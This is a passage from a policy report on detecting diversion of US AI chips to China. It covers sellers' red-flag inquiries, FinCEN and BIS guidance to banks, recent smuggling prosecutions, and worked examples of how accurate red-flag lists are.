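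This matches the May 2025 flag for an undisclosed ultimate parent. It also resembles flag 21 in Supplement No. 3, which concerns orders with an uncertain ultimate owner or user. BIS wants sellers to resolve that flag before proceeding, particularly for advanced computing items, because their sellers typically know who the owner is.

The seller sends five questions:

1. Who owns the Cypriot company, and who owns each company above it?
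2. Where does each of those companies have its headquarters?
3. Who appoints the Lisbon company's directors, and who is paying for the servers?
4. Is any direct or indirect owner on the Entity List or another restricted-party list?
5. If the names are confidential, will the buyer give them to the seller's compliance staff under a nondisclosure agreement?

The fifth question gives an honest buyer a way to resolve the red flag. Investors often have good reasons to keep their names from a salesperson, but fewer to keep them from a compliance officer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

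The seller also asks for the Cypriot company's share register, any group accounts (which normally name the parent) and evidence of where the money comes from. It checks the Cypriot registry itself and finds that a corporate-services firm holds the shares for somebody else. The buyer says it is too new to have accounts. It then offers a signed certification that it will comply with the EAR and a letter in which its lawyer states that the ultimate parent "is not a Chinese company".

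The letter is better than nothing, but it doesn't resolve the flag. The lawyer works for the buyer. The wording leaves out Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and a company headquartered in Shenzhen might be incorporated somewhere else. The letter also gives no name, so the seller can't search the restricted-party lists.

BIS (2026) confirmed in May that the location of the parent company's headquarters can decide whether a sale needs a license. A seller that doesn't know this location shouldn't ship.

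The seller's remaining options are to refuse the order or apply for a license. An application would probably stall, because BIS is likely to ask for the parent company's name and can pause the review deadline until it gets an answer. Applying makes sense only if the buyer is willing to give BIS the name it won't give the seller. Otherwise the seller should refuse the order and offer to reopen it if the buyer names its parent.

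If the buyer takes three weeks to name its parent company, the seller should check when that parent acquired its shares. A transfer dated just after the seller's first question would suggest that someone had replaced the previous owner with one more likely to seem acceptable.

BIS's flag 29 sets a stricter rule for a similar problem. A seller that knows a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List must find out how much of the party that owner holds. If it can't, it must get a license where the owner's listing would require one. BIS suspended this flag until November 9, 2026, so a seller should check whether it is now in force.

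BIS tells firms that ship after resolving a red flag to keep detailed records of the information they received, how they verified it and how they reached their decision. The same habits are worth keeping for a refusal. The Lisbon file should contain:

- the order and all correspondence with the buyer, including the salesperson's messages;
- a dated note of each flag and who noticed it;
- the five questions and the buyer's replies, in the buyer's own words;
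- the registry extracts, with the date and the name of the employee who downloaded them;
- the restricted-party searches, including spellings that produced no match;
- notes of any calls to BIS, with the official's name and what the official said;
- the decision, who made it, the reasons, and what evidence would change it.

The EAR generally require firms to keep export records for five years. BIS amended the recordkeeping part of the regulations in November 2026, so a chip seller should check the current text.

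A file can also hurt the seller. If it records serious doubts and the seller shipped without resolving them, BIS has written evidence of what the seller knew. The file still matters if the seller refuses the order, because the Lisbon company could approach the seller's German office or one of its distributors the following month, and BIS can attribute what the Texas staff learned to the whole firm. The seller needs to tell everyone who might receive the same order about the refusal.

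### How inquiries go wrong

The simplest mistake is to stop inquiring after receiving a signed form, as TE Connectivity did with its distributors' false certificates. A compliance officer can catch some false names by phoning the supposed end user on a number found independently of the certificate.

Compliance staff also can't resolve a red flag they don't know about. Salespeople usually hear the awkward facts first, and they may lose a commission if the sale falls through. Some hide those facts, as TE's sales staff in China did. Reporting them to senior company officials, as BIS wants, works only if those officials are honest. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder who was also an executive vice president and a board member. BIS values the servers in the alleged conspiracy at $2.5 billion, far more than the $510 million in Warren's June letter, and says they went through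 cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. A firm could reduce this risk by letting compliance staff read the sales correspondence and block an order without needing a sales executive's approval.

A third mistake is to clear flags one at a time. The Lisbon buyer has an innocent explanation for declining installation, another for using a freight forwarder's warehouse, and another for hiding its owner. Each explanation may sound reasonable, but few honest buyers would need all three.

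A hypothetical example shows how much it matters to consider red flags together. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 new buyers are fronts for smugglers. Among honest buyers, 20 percent decline installation, 10 percent use a forwarder's address and 10 percent won't name their parent company. Among fronts, 80 percent do each of these things. If the seller looks only at declined installation, it flags 80 fronts and 1,980 honest buyers, so a flagged buyer has about a 4 percent chance of being a front. If the three facts are independent within each group, about 51 fronts and 20 honest buyers show all of them. A buyer who shows all three then has about a 72 percent chance of being a front, and it would be hard to deny that this is a high probability.

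In practice, red flags are often related, as they tend to be for a young company, so this method can overstate the risk. BIS asks firms to reevaluate "all the information" after an inquiry, which is easier if one person writes a short assessment of the whole order instead of checking off each flag.

The last mistake is to wait for BIS without a plan. BIS doesn't say that its silence amounts to approval. After four months, with the servers in storage and the customer looking elsewhere, a sales team may start to argue that BIS would have objected by now. In the CSIS survey, 42 percent of firms reported inventory costs from delays and 12 percent reported late penalties. Timura and Toussaint advise exporters to build in longer lead times. The contract can also let either side cancel without penalty if no license arrives by a certain date, and the seller can decide before applying for the license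 that it will cancel if none has arrived by then.

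## What banks are told to look for and how they report it

Suppose the Texas seller had accepted the Lisbon order and the buyer had paid the $60 million by bank transfer. The buyer's bank in Portugal would probably know more about the buyer's owners than the seller does, because European banks must identify the people behind a corporate customer. The seller's bank in Texas would see a large payment from a new foreign customer and perhaps an invoice number. Unlike the seller, the Texas bank must tell the government if the payment looks suspicious.

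The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to report suspicious transactions. According to FinCEN, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity or have no apparent lawful purpose. Evading export controls counts as illegal activity. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the facts that prompt the report, and it may not tell the customer about it.

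"Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than the "high probability" in BIS's definition of knowledge. A bank may therefore have to report a payment that it can still lawfully process, which gives the bank an option between clearing a customer and dropping them.

### How a typology is made and used

FinCEN has issued advisories to banks about money-laundering schemes since 1996, the same year as BIS's Supplement No. 3. In 2020 it added alerts, which cover urgent threats, and notices, which are narrower. These publications often describe how a scheme works and list its red flags.

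Much of the information behind red-flag guidance comes from banks. In August 2025, FinCEN (2025) published an advisory on Chinese money-laundering networks that work for Mexican drug cartels. An accompanying analysis covered 137,153 reports that financial institutions had filed over five years, involving $312 billion in suspicious transactions, according to RegReport's *Chinese money launderers in U.S., used by Mexico-based drug cartels* (2025). Across thousands of reports, FinCEN could see a pattern that no single bank could have seen in its own accounts.

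A bank's compliance team then turns as much of the typology as it can into rules for its monitoring software. One rule might flag any payment above $1 million from a company less than a year old to an electronics exporter. Analysts review the flagged payments, dismiss many of them and file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the rest. Some red flags, such as a customer's refusal to name its owner, don't appear in payment data, so the bank has to train its account managers to notice and report them.

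FinCEN also gives each typology a key term, a short code that banks enter in a specific field of the SAR and repeat in its written account. Investigators can search for the code instead of guessing which words a bank used. FinCEN says 464 agencies have access to its search tool and that their staff ran more than 2.5 million searches in fiscal year 2025. Without the codes, the few reports about smuggled electronics would be hard to find among the 4.8 million SARs filed that year.

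### The alerts on export controls

FinCEN and BIS first used this method together in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their alert listed goods Russia was likely to want, including integrated circuits, and gave banks the key term FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. One of its red flags was a large purchase from an electronics wholesaler on a business credit card.

In May 2023 the agencies added flags based on dates. They told banks to look at customers that traded in any of nine categories of goods and were outside the countries that had joined the sanctions on Russia. A customer was suspicious if it was incorporated after February 24, 2022, the day of the invasion, or if it was older but had begun buying such goods, or buying far more of them, after that day. Two years later, BIS used the same design in the first two flags for AI chip sellers, with October 2022 as the cutoff. The design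 suits Russia better, because few honest companies outside Russia had a reason to start buying these goods in the month of the invasion, whereas most newer AI companies match the chip flags.

The third document extended the method to the rest of the world. FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) introduced the key term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT and 13 red flags. Five of them mostly concern how the buyer pays or how the goods travel:

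- a letter of credit that consigns the goods to the issuing bank, with no end user named in the documents;
- an open line of credit involving a known transshipment country or a sensitive product;
- a price well above the market;
- a last-minute change that routes a payment away from a country of concern;
- a payment from a likely transshipment point, or an odd shipping route.

The other eight concern the parties and what they are buying:

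- little or no web presence;
- a refusal to give details of the end user, end use or owners;
- a phone number from the wrong country;
- a mail center, trading company or logistics company as the consignee;
- goods that don't fit the buyer's business;
- a name or address similar to one on a restricted-party list;
- a supposedly civilian buyer at a military address;
- premises or owners shared with a listed party.

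The Lisbon order matches at least three of these: the web presence, the consignee and the hidden owner. Whether the Texas bank would notice depends on how the buyer pays. If the bank issues or handles a letter of credit, it receives invoices and shipping documents that show the forwarder's warehouse. For an ordinary transfer, the bank may see only names, account numbers and an amount.

### What the reports contained

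FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023, analyzes 333 reports that mentioned the Russia alerts and were filed between June 28, 2022, and July 12, 2023. The reports describe almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million each, though the total includes attempted payments and follow-up reports on continuing activity. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 96 percent of the reports.

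FinCEN received 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, which covers most of the same period, so only about one in 14,000 mentioned the alerts. More than half of the people and companies that banks reported had US addresses. Russia came next with 322 references, followed by China with 130 and Hong Kong with 126.

In one case, a US maker of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia until October 2022, when payments began arriving from a company in Central Asia instead. A bank can spot that kind of substitution by comparing a customer's payments over time. Judging the goods is harder because in most cases the transaction details did not specify the exact item, and the bank worked out the company's industry from its customer files or public sources.

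BIS seems to be acting on a smaller share of these reports than before. In May 2023 Axelrod, then BIS's enforcement chief, said the agency had found one in three of the reports with the Russia code useful and had acted on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). By late October 2024 BIS had acted on about 13 percent of the reports it had reviewed, according to the same publication's *BIS ‘Asking More’ of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says* (2024). The two figures may not cover the same kinds of report, since the worldwide key term didn't exist in May 2023. Acting on a report can also mean only passing along a lead or adding to an Entity List case.

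Axelrod told banks that a report is more useful if it starts with a summary naming the person or company of concern and puts transaction details in an attachment. It should describe recent activity, because BIS can rarely use anything more than five years old. It should also cite the exact source of any damaging information, explain the foreign party's ties to the country or party of concern, and show an obvious link to the United States.

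That last request is hard to meet for AI chips. The suspicious payment may come after the export, for example when a Malaysian trading company resells American servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. A US bank might see the payment if the two companies settle in dollars, but it would look like business between two foreign firms, and BIS says it often can't use reports of that kind. The bank would have to connect the payment to an earlier American sale that another bank probably handled.

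### BIS's guidance of October 2024

Banks told BIS they were unsure how much checking it wanted. Axelrod acknowledged that export controls are harder for banks than most financial sanctions, which he called mostly "binary" because they prohibit most dealings with a named party. Under BIS's rules, whether a transaction is allowed also depends on the item, the destination and the use.

BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) divides a bank's work into three stages.

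BIS recommends that banks screen new customers against its restricted-party lists and against lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia. Where appropriate, banks should also screen those customers' own customers. Axelrod said this unusual step was for customers that export the high-priority goods. Dane Shelly of Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, suggested that banks ask such customers for a list of their main trading partners. If a customer appears on one of the lists and exports controlled goods, the bank should ask it to certify that it has adequate export controls. Abdelhady (2024), in *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance*, notes that BIS doesn't expect the bank to verify the certification. The certification may be useful mainly as evidence in a later case against a customer that lied.

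After payments have gone through, BIS recommends that banks review them for red flags. It doesn't expect them to do this in real time, because they usually lack the information. But what a bank learns from one payment can give it "knowledge" about the next. BIS picks out four flags that it says "demonstrate a high probability of evasion":

1. The customer refuses to give details of end users, end uses or ownership.
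2. A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list.
3. A company shares premises with a listed party, or a transaction involves an address that BIS considers high-risk.
4. Someone reroutes a payment at the last minute away from a country of concern.

A bank that can't resolve one of these four red flags should stop handling transactions for the parties involved, or it risks liability under General Prohibition Ten. BIS doesn't rank the red flags for chip sellers this way, so its advice to banks is clearer in this respect. The advice is also questionable, because shared premises can be as innocent here as under the address flags for chip sellers, and similar names are common, especially when banks write Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. The 2023 notice says that no single financial red flag is necessarily a sign of wrongdoing, and the 2024 guidance repeats that warning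 just before it introduces the four exceptions.

A bank can clear a flag by confirming that the item isn't subject to the EAR, needs no license, or already has one. BIS won't confirm to a bank that a license exists, so the bank has to get a copy from its customer.

Real-time screening, the third stage, applies to cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports. BIS recommends it only against lists of people and companies denied export privileges, military-intelligence bodies in ten countries, and selected Entity List parties, including those subject to special rules on advanced computing. The bank should check every name it has in the ordinary course of business, but it needn't ask for more names just to screen them. If it finds a match, it should hold the payment until it establishes that the export is lawful. A newly formed front company would pass this screening because its name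 isn't on any list.

The guidance isn't binding, but Axelrod said a bank with a better method should document why it is better. He warned that simply ignoring the guidance would be "leaving yourself open".

### Signs specific to AI chips

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes four main methods: using intermediaries, hiding a company's real owners, using cryptocurrency and other technologies, and exploiting shipping. "Proliferation financing" means paying for weapons of mass destruction or the goods needed to make them. FATF found that only 16 percent of the countries it and its partner bodies had assessed were enforcing the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation well.

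The first two methods fit a chip-smuggling front company well. But FATF's binding standards on proliferation concern UN sanctions, which don't include the US controls on selling AI chips to China. A bank in Malaysia could follow the standards fully without checking whether a customer's servers needed a US license.

FinCEN comes closest to a warning about AI chips in its 2023 notice with BIS. The agencies tell banks to review any description of the goods and to scrutinize "disruptive technology", including AI chips and graphics processing units. They don't name chip models or typical prices, or describe how smugglers pay. Given how rarely the Russia reports identified the item, many banks will never see a description that mentions AI chips or graphics processing units.

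As of mid-June 2026, FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* included no alert, advisory or notice with a title about AI chips or rented computing power. FinCEN also issues non-public advisories, so it may have told some banks more. It does publish on narrow topics. In the first half of 2026 it issued an alert on fraud in child-nutrition programs in Minnesota and a notice on human trafficking at the World Cup. Law firms have tried to provide the missing guidance, and Morrison Foerster's February 2026 article on the AI chip trade includes compliance advice for banks.

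FinCEN's June list predates BIS's remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Before the rule, a bank that saw a Chinese company paying to rent chips had little to report, because such rentals were mostly lawful. After it, some of those payments could be evidence of an unlicensed transfer. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 760 chips that cross BIS's threshold cost about $1.1 million a month. A bank could look for regular payments of that size from Chinese-owned companies to a data center. It would still miss data centers with many smaller Chinese customers, and it couldn't tell from the payments whether a data center had a license.

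### Banks compared with chip and cloud firms

Red-flag lists are the easiest part of the banking model to copy, and BIS gives them to chip sellers and cloud providers. The table compares the other parts.

| | US banks | US chip sellers and cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Must file a SAR on suspicious transactions, generally from $5,000 | No general duty to report a suspicious customer |
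| Protection from lawsuits | Federal law protects banks that file SARs, including voluntary ones | No equivalent; BIS counts a tip in the firm's favor if it later investigates the firm |
| Confidentiality | A bank may not tell the customer about a SAR | No general ban on telling the customer |
| Supervision | Examiners regularly review the bank's program, and FinCEN can fine it | No routine examination; BIS mostly investigates suspected violations |
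| Sharing between firms | Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered firms that share suspicions | No equivalent program |
| Feedback | Published analyses, meetings with investigators, and sometimes information from BIS after a SAR | Mainly private letters and requests from BIS, and published settlements |

Suppose an American cloud provider finds that a customer has lied about having a parent company in Shenzhen. The provider closes the account, and the customer opens one with a competitor the next day. The provider has no standard form for reporting the customer and no code that would direct its report to the right investigator. If the customer turns out to be innocent and sues, the provider lacks the legal protection a bank has.

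A cloud provider may not be legally free to report a customer to BIS. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, generally bars companies that offer remote computing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies and customer consent. A provider could put that consent in its contracts, but one that hasn't may need a lawyer before it reports anything. The act is less strict about giving the same account records to another private company, although the provider's contracts and other privacy laws may forbid it.

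The provider also has no system like the banks' for sharing information about suspicious customers. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information under section 314(b), and in June 2026 FinCEN encouraged them to use it more, including against sanctions evasion, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026). Competing cloud companies that shared a list of customers to refuse would risk violating antitrust law. Because providers don't file reports to a common database, officials can't easily see when one buyer has tried several providers under different names.

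After a bank files a SAR, BIS may send it information that "would establish knowledge" of a violation. BIS then expects the bank to stop providing services for the goods involved and, if appropriate, to drop the customer. This resembles a "red flag" letter to an exporter, except that the bank started the exchange. The bank also no longer has to make the hardest judgment, which is whether its suspicion was right.

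### What the banking model costs

Monitoring and reporting suspicious activity is expensive for banks. They need software and analysts, must keep records for five years, and face large penalties if examiners find the program inadequate. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases, including one against TD Bank. Banks seldom get into trouble for reporting an innocent customer, so they have a reason to file a report when in doubt. Researchers have studied the over-reporting that can result.

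Hurley (2025), the Treasury Department's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, told compliance officers that the system undermines their mission by making them waste time and resources. Hurley wants examiners to "replace subjective assessments of process with objective measures of output", according to FindKnowDo's *Treasury Under Secretary Recommends BSA/AML Reform*. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to propose new rules on money laundering, whistleblower program* (2025) reported that Treasury also said it was working to let banks give less attention to lower risks. FinCEN proposed a broad reform of bank programs in April 2026.

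Customers bear some of the burden too. When banks can't resolve a flag, the safest course is often to close the account, which is known as de-risking. Abdelhady argues that BIS's 2024 advice to weigh its lists heavily could in effect ban listed companies from US financial services, as individual banks each refuse to serve them. If cloud providers behaved the same way, a small Malaysian AI company with one Chinese shareholder might be unable to rent chips from anyone, even though no official had decided to bar it.

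AI chip sales don't need a reporting system nearly as large as the one for banks. Banks report on millions of transactions a year, many of them small, while large AI server orders are much rarer and go through fairly few manufacturers and distributors. Legal protection for good-faith reports and a standard form would cost firms little. Routine examinations and a penalty for every missed report would cost much more, and would give chip sellers the same incentive banks have to report nearly every customer.

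## Testing whether the lists catch diversion

A list of red flags can fail by missing smugglers, or by matching so many honest buyers that sellers stop taking it seriously. BIS doesn't appear to have published a test of its lists for either problem. The best public evidence about missed smugglers comes from prosecutions, because investigators can recover the emails, payments and shipping records behind a sale.

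### What sellers could see in five cases

The table applies BIS's eleven flags for chip sellers to five cases. BIS published the flags in May 2025, after most of these orders, so the cases can show whether the warning signs existed but not whether sellers would have heeded the list. Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty, as has one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case, but most of the rest is allegation.

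| Case | Orders | What the seller could have noticed | Matching flags | What the seller did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Thai companies | October 2023 to April 2024 | A China-based associate on the emails, nobody from the Thai buyer, and an end user that the chip maker couldn't verify | 5 | Questioned the first order; neither sale went through |
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | No earlier chip purchases, ten years without business, a vacant office suite | 1 and arguably 8 | Accepted a false statement about the end user and shipped |
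| EarthMade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | Unclear; the buyer was an American reseller with false end-user documents | Unclear | Sold the servers |
| Super Micro's Southeast Asian buyer | 2024 to 2025 | Servers sitting in a warehouse months after delivery | Possibly 10 | Approved sales on false records, then counted replicas in an audit |
| B300 servers in Taiwan | Probably late 2025 to 2026 | Unclear; company insiders allegedly took part | Unclear | Released servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China |

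Screening seems to have worked in the Thai case, partly because the buyers revealed a link to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a man acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 and certified that they weren't going to China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million and asked the seller to copy two associates on its emails about the compliance review. The seller replied that one associate's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April the same man tried to buy 500 more servers in the name of a second Thai company, again without success.

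The signed certification had been no use to the seller. An email thread exposed the buyers, and none of the eleven flags covers who is copied on emails. The group had worked on what a seller is more likely to check. In a 2023 group chat, one defendant passed on a request for details of the company's customers and revenue, and pointed out that a large reseller had a nice website and public earnings reports. Another replied that weeks earlier he had faked his own.

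Hao Global would have passed the date check that BIS later recommended, because its owner, Alan Hsu, founded it in 2014. But it did no business until October 2024, when it began buying Nvidia chips while operating out of a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Flag 1 would still have applied, because the company had never bought AI chips before. A seller who visited the suite would also have had reason to question a first order worth $10.8 million.

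The Wire China, citing Hsu's plea agreement, identifies the seller as Lenovo. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The sale therefore appeared to be domestic, and domestic sales need no export license. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million and paid for roughly a third of them before the scheme ended.

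### Who had the better view

Over $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China helped fund the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Lenovo presumably saw payments from a Texas company, but Hao Global's bank could see large sums from abroad reach a company that had been dormant for a decade and then go to an electronics supplier. Any report the bank filed would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it noticed this pattern.

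A warehouse company saw even clearer signs of diversion. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's affidavit in a related case, describes orders that gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork would normally include. Visiting "engineers" opened the boxes, and the company's representative photographed Nvidia products inside. The representative told agents about the pallets on May 10, 2025, and two days later agents found workers covering the Nvidia brand with a fake one. BIS published its guidance, aimed mainly at chip sellers, the next day.

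The government also knew things the seller may not have known. Agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on February 24, 2025. On March 14, a Houston company that matches Hao Global's description scheduled another pickup at its supplier's distribution center, according to a second agent's affidavit (Fox, *Criminal Complaint*, 2025). A "red flag" letter might have stopped that sale, but investigators sometimes keep quiet so that they can follow the goods to other members of a network.

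In other cases, prosecutors accuse the people who would have seen the flags. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies don't usually need AI servers, which is the reasoning behind flag 6. But EarthMade's owner is the defendant, and the manufacturers that supplied EarthMade would not have seen who was paying it.

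Prosecutors in Florida describe an even plainer mismatch between an order and the customer's business. The buyer was called Janford Realtor but never did any real-estate business, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Prosecutors also charged the man whose company allegedly supplied the chips.

In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The charges concern what the men told the suppliers, so the case offers little evidence of what the suppliers could have checked.

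### When the inspection is staged

The two newest cases suggest that smugglers have prepared for the site visits BIS recommends. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Super Micro's buyer had sent the real servers to China before Super Micro audited it in August 2025. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the conspirators later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

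Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including a senior Nvidia manager they called the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The case concerns 130 servers with B300 chips, which went on sale after BIS published its flags. Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, reports that the group allegedly forged documents and staged a data-center audit. Authorities seized 56 of the servers at the border. Violating US chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so the charges include breach of trust.

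The servers in a staged warehouse sit unused, which is itself a warning sign. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight chips that could rent for $2 an hour, an honest owner that left them in boxes would forgo about $800,000 a day in rent. An auditor could have asked why nobody had plugged them in. None of the eleven flags covers a buyer that has taken delivery of servers but isn't using any. Auditors could also start up a few randomly chosen servers, a test that would be much harder to fake than a count.

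None of this protects a seller whose own executives take part in the scheme. Supermicro says the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Its co-founder, Wally Liaw, pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). After the indictment, two board members took charge of an internal investigation, according to Gerut's *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (2026).

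### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The seller's doubts helped stop a deal in only one of the five cases, but this doesn't show how often screening works. Most of the successes are missing because there is usually nothing to prosecute when a seller asks a hard question and the buyer disappears. The best smugglers are missing too, since someone who bought a company with a real trading history, rented a real data center and kept Chinese associates off the emails might never appear in court. The flags probably look more useful in these cases than they would against smugglers who haven't been caught.

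The sample also depends on how actively the government investigates. Dozens of Commerce Department investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to CBS News reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they started passing cases to the FBI. A drop in new cases from that period would therefore be weak evidence that the May 2025 guidance had deterred anyone.

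One of the affected investigations reportedly concerned Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer in Singapore. Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion in Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a November 11 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is nearly twice the value of the purchases in the Super Micro indictment. The letter cites reports that Commerce's investigation moved to the Justice Department, and then changed, after Nvidia representatives had been in contact with Commerce officials.

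A week later, 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) noted that US officials had already reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. An investigation that compared Nvidia's internal warnings with its later sales would be far better evidence about red flags than the five cases above.

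### How many honest buyers a flag stops

Prosecutions can't show how often a flag matches an honest customer. A made-up example can at least show why the answer matters.

Suppose a seller has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 plan to divert their chips, making diverters one-fifth as common as in the earlier example about combining flags. Suppose also that a red flag matches 80 percent of diverters and only 5 percent of honest customers, which would make it better than most of the flags on BIS's list. It would match 16 diverters and 499 honest customers, so about 3 percent of the 515 flagged customers would be diverters.

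The seller can use several such flags together. The table assumes that the flags are equally accurate and independent of each other.

| When the seller treats a customer as suspicious | Diverters caught, out of 20 | Honest customers caught, out of 9,980 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two flags matches | 19 | 973 | 2% |
| A single flag matches | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| Both of two flags match | 13 | 25 | 34% |
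| All three of three flags match | 10 | 1 | 89% |

Requiring two flags instead of one eliminates 95 percent of the false alarms but misses three more diverters. The one-flag threshold makes sense for deciding which customers to question, and the two-flag threshold for deciding which to refuse. If an inquiry takes ten hours, 515 of them would keep about three people busy for a year, which costs little compared with one diverted order worth $60 million. But a seller that refused every customer with at least one flag would turn away 31 honest firms for each diverter.

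Real flags are less accurate. Flag 1, which covers customers that had no chips before October 2022, might match 90 percent of diverters and 60 percent of honest customers, because many AI companies are new. It would match 18 diverters and 5,988 honest firms. About 0.3 percent of the matched customers would be diverters, compared with 0.2 percent of customers picked at random.

Flags also overlap, especially for young companies. Suppose that among firms matching the first flag, half of the honest ones and 90 percent of the diverters also match the second. Requiring both flags would pick out about 14 diverters and 250 honest firms. Only about 5 percent of those firms would be diverters, so the second flag would lose most of its benefit.

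Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published the figures needed to replace these guesses. A large seller could work out each flag's false-alarm rate from its own files by checking what share of its long-standing customers match it. Measuring the share of diverters each flag catches would be harder, because the seller doesn't know who all the diverters are. That share will probably fall once smugglers have read the list.

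### What a seller gains by ignoring a flag

On the Lisbon order, a 5 percent chance of the maximum $120 million penalty would cancel out the seller's $6 million profit. In the example, a customer with one flag has a 3 percent chance of being a diverter, so a seller that cared only about money could ship to that customer without asking any questions, even if every diversion led to the maximum penalty.

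Two independent flags raise the chance of diversion to 34 percent, which should be enough reason to refuse the sale if every diversion were penalized. BIS doesn't catch them all, though. If only one in ten led to the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be about $4 million, and the sale would still be worth making financially. Real sellers are more careful than this calculation implies, partly because executives can go to prison and a company can lose its export privileges. But even an accurate flag needs enforcement to be effective, and enforcement was apparently in trouble in 2025.

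Banks face nearly the opposite incentive. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a bank that can see how suspicious each payment looks and a government that can't. The government relies on the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. It fines the bank for failing to report a payment that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer.

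With no fines, the bank has little reason to monitor payments. Moderate fines make it monitor them and report the worst ones. If the fines keep rising, the bank starts to report payments that look only slightly odd, because each extra report takes little effort and reduces its risk of a fine. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

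The chip example shows how much information can be lost when sellers report more customers. Suppose an agency has time to investigate 100 customers. If sellers report only customers with two independent flags, the agency receives about 38 names and can find all 13 diverters among them. If sellers report everyone with a single flag, it picks 100 names from 515 and finds about three diverters. If sellers report all 10,000 customers, it will probably find none.

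Takáts supports the model with US data. Fines and suspicious activity reports rose over about a decade, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, since prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as their shift in focus to terrorism after 2001. Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

Chip sellers already face something like that fee, because they lose the profit on any order they refuse, whereas a bank can usually keep the account of a customer it reports. The model therefore gives little reason to expect sellers to turn away buyers as readily as banks report customers, at least when the orders are large. It applies better to small customers, whose business may not be worth ten hours of checking.

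License applications are a closer match to bank reports. A nervous seller might apply for a license it doesn't need rather than lose the sale. BIS would then have more applications to review and less reason to suspect any particular one. The long waits for licenses in 2025 and 2026 probably discourage unnecessary applications.

### Experiments with fraud checklists

For decades, auditors have used lists of red flags to judge whether a company's managers are falsifying its accounts. Researchers have tested whether these lists help, and the results are discouraging.

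Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, gave more than 100 auditors information about a company and asked them to assess the risk of fraud. Some used a questionnaire of red flags and others relied on their own judgment. Those who used the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. The two groups did about equally well when the company was honest, but the auditors without the questionnaire did better when fraud was present.

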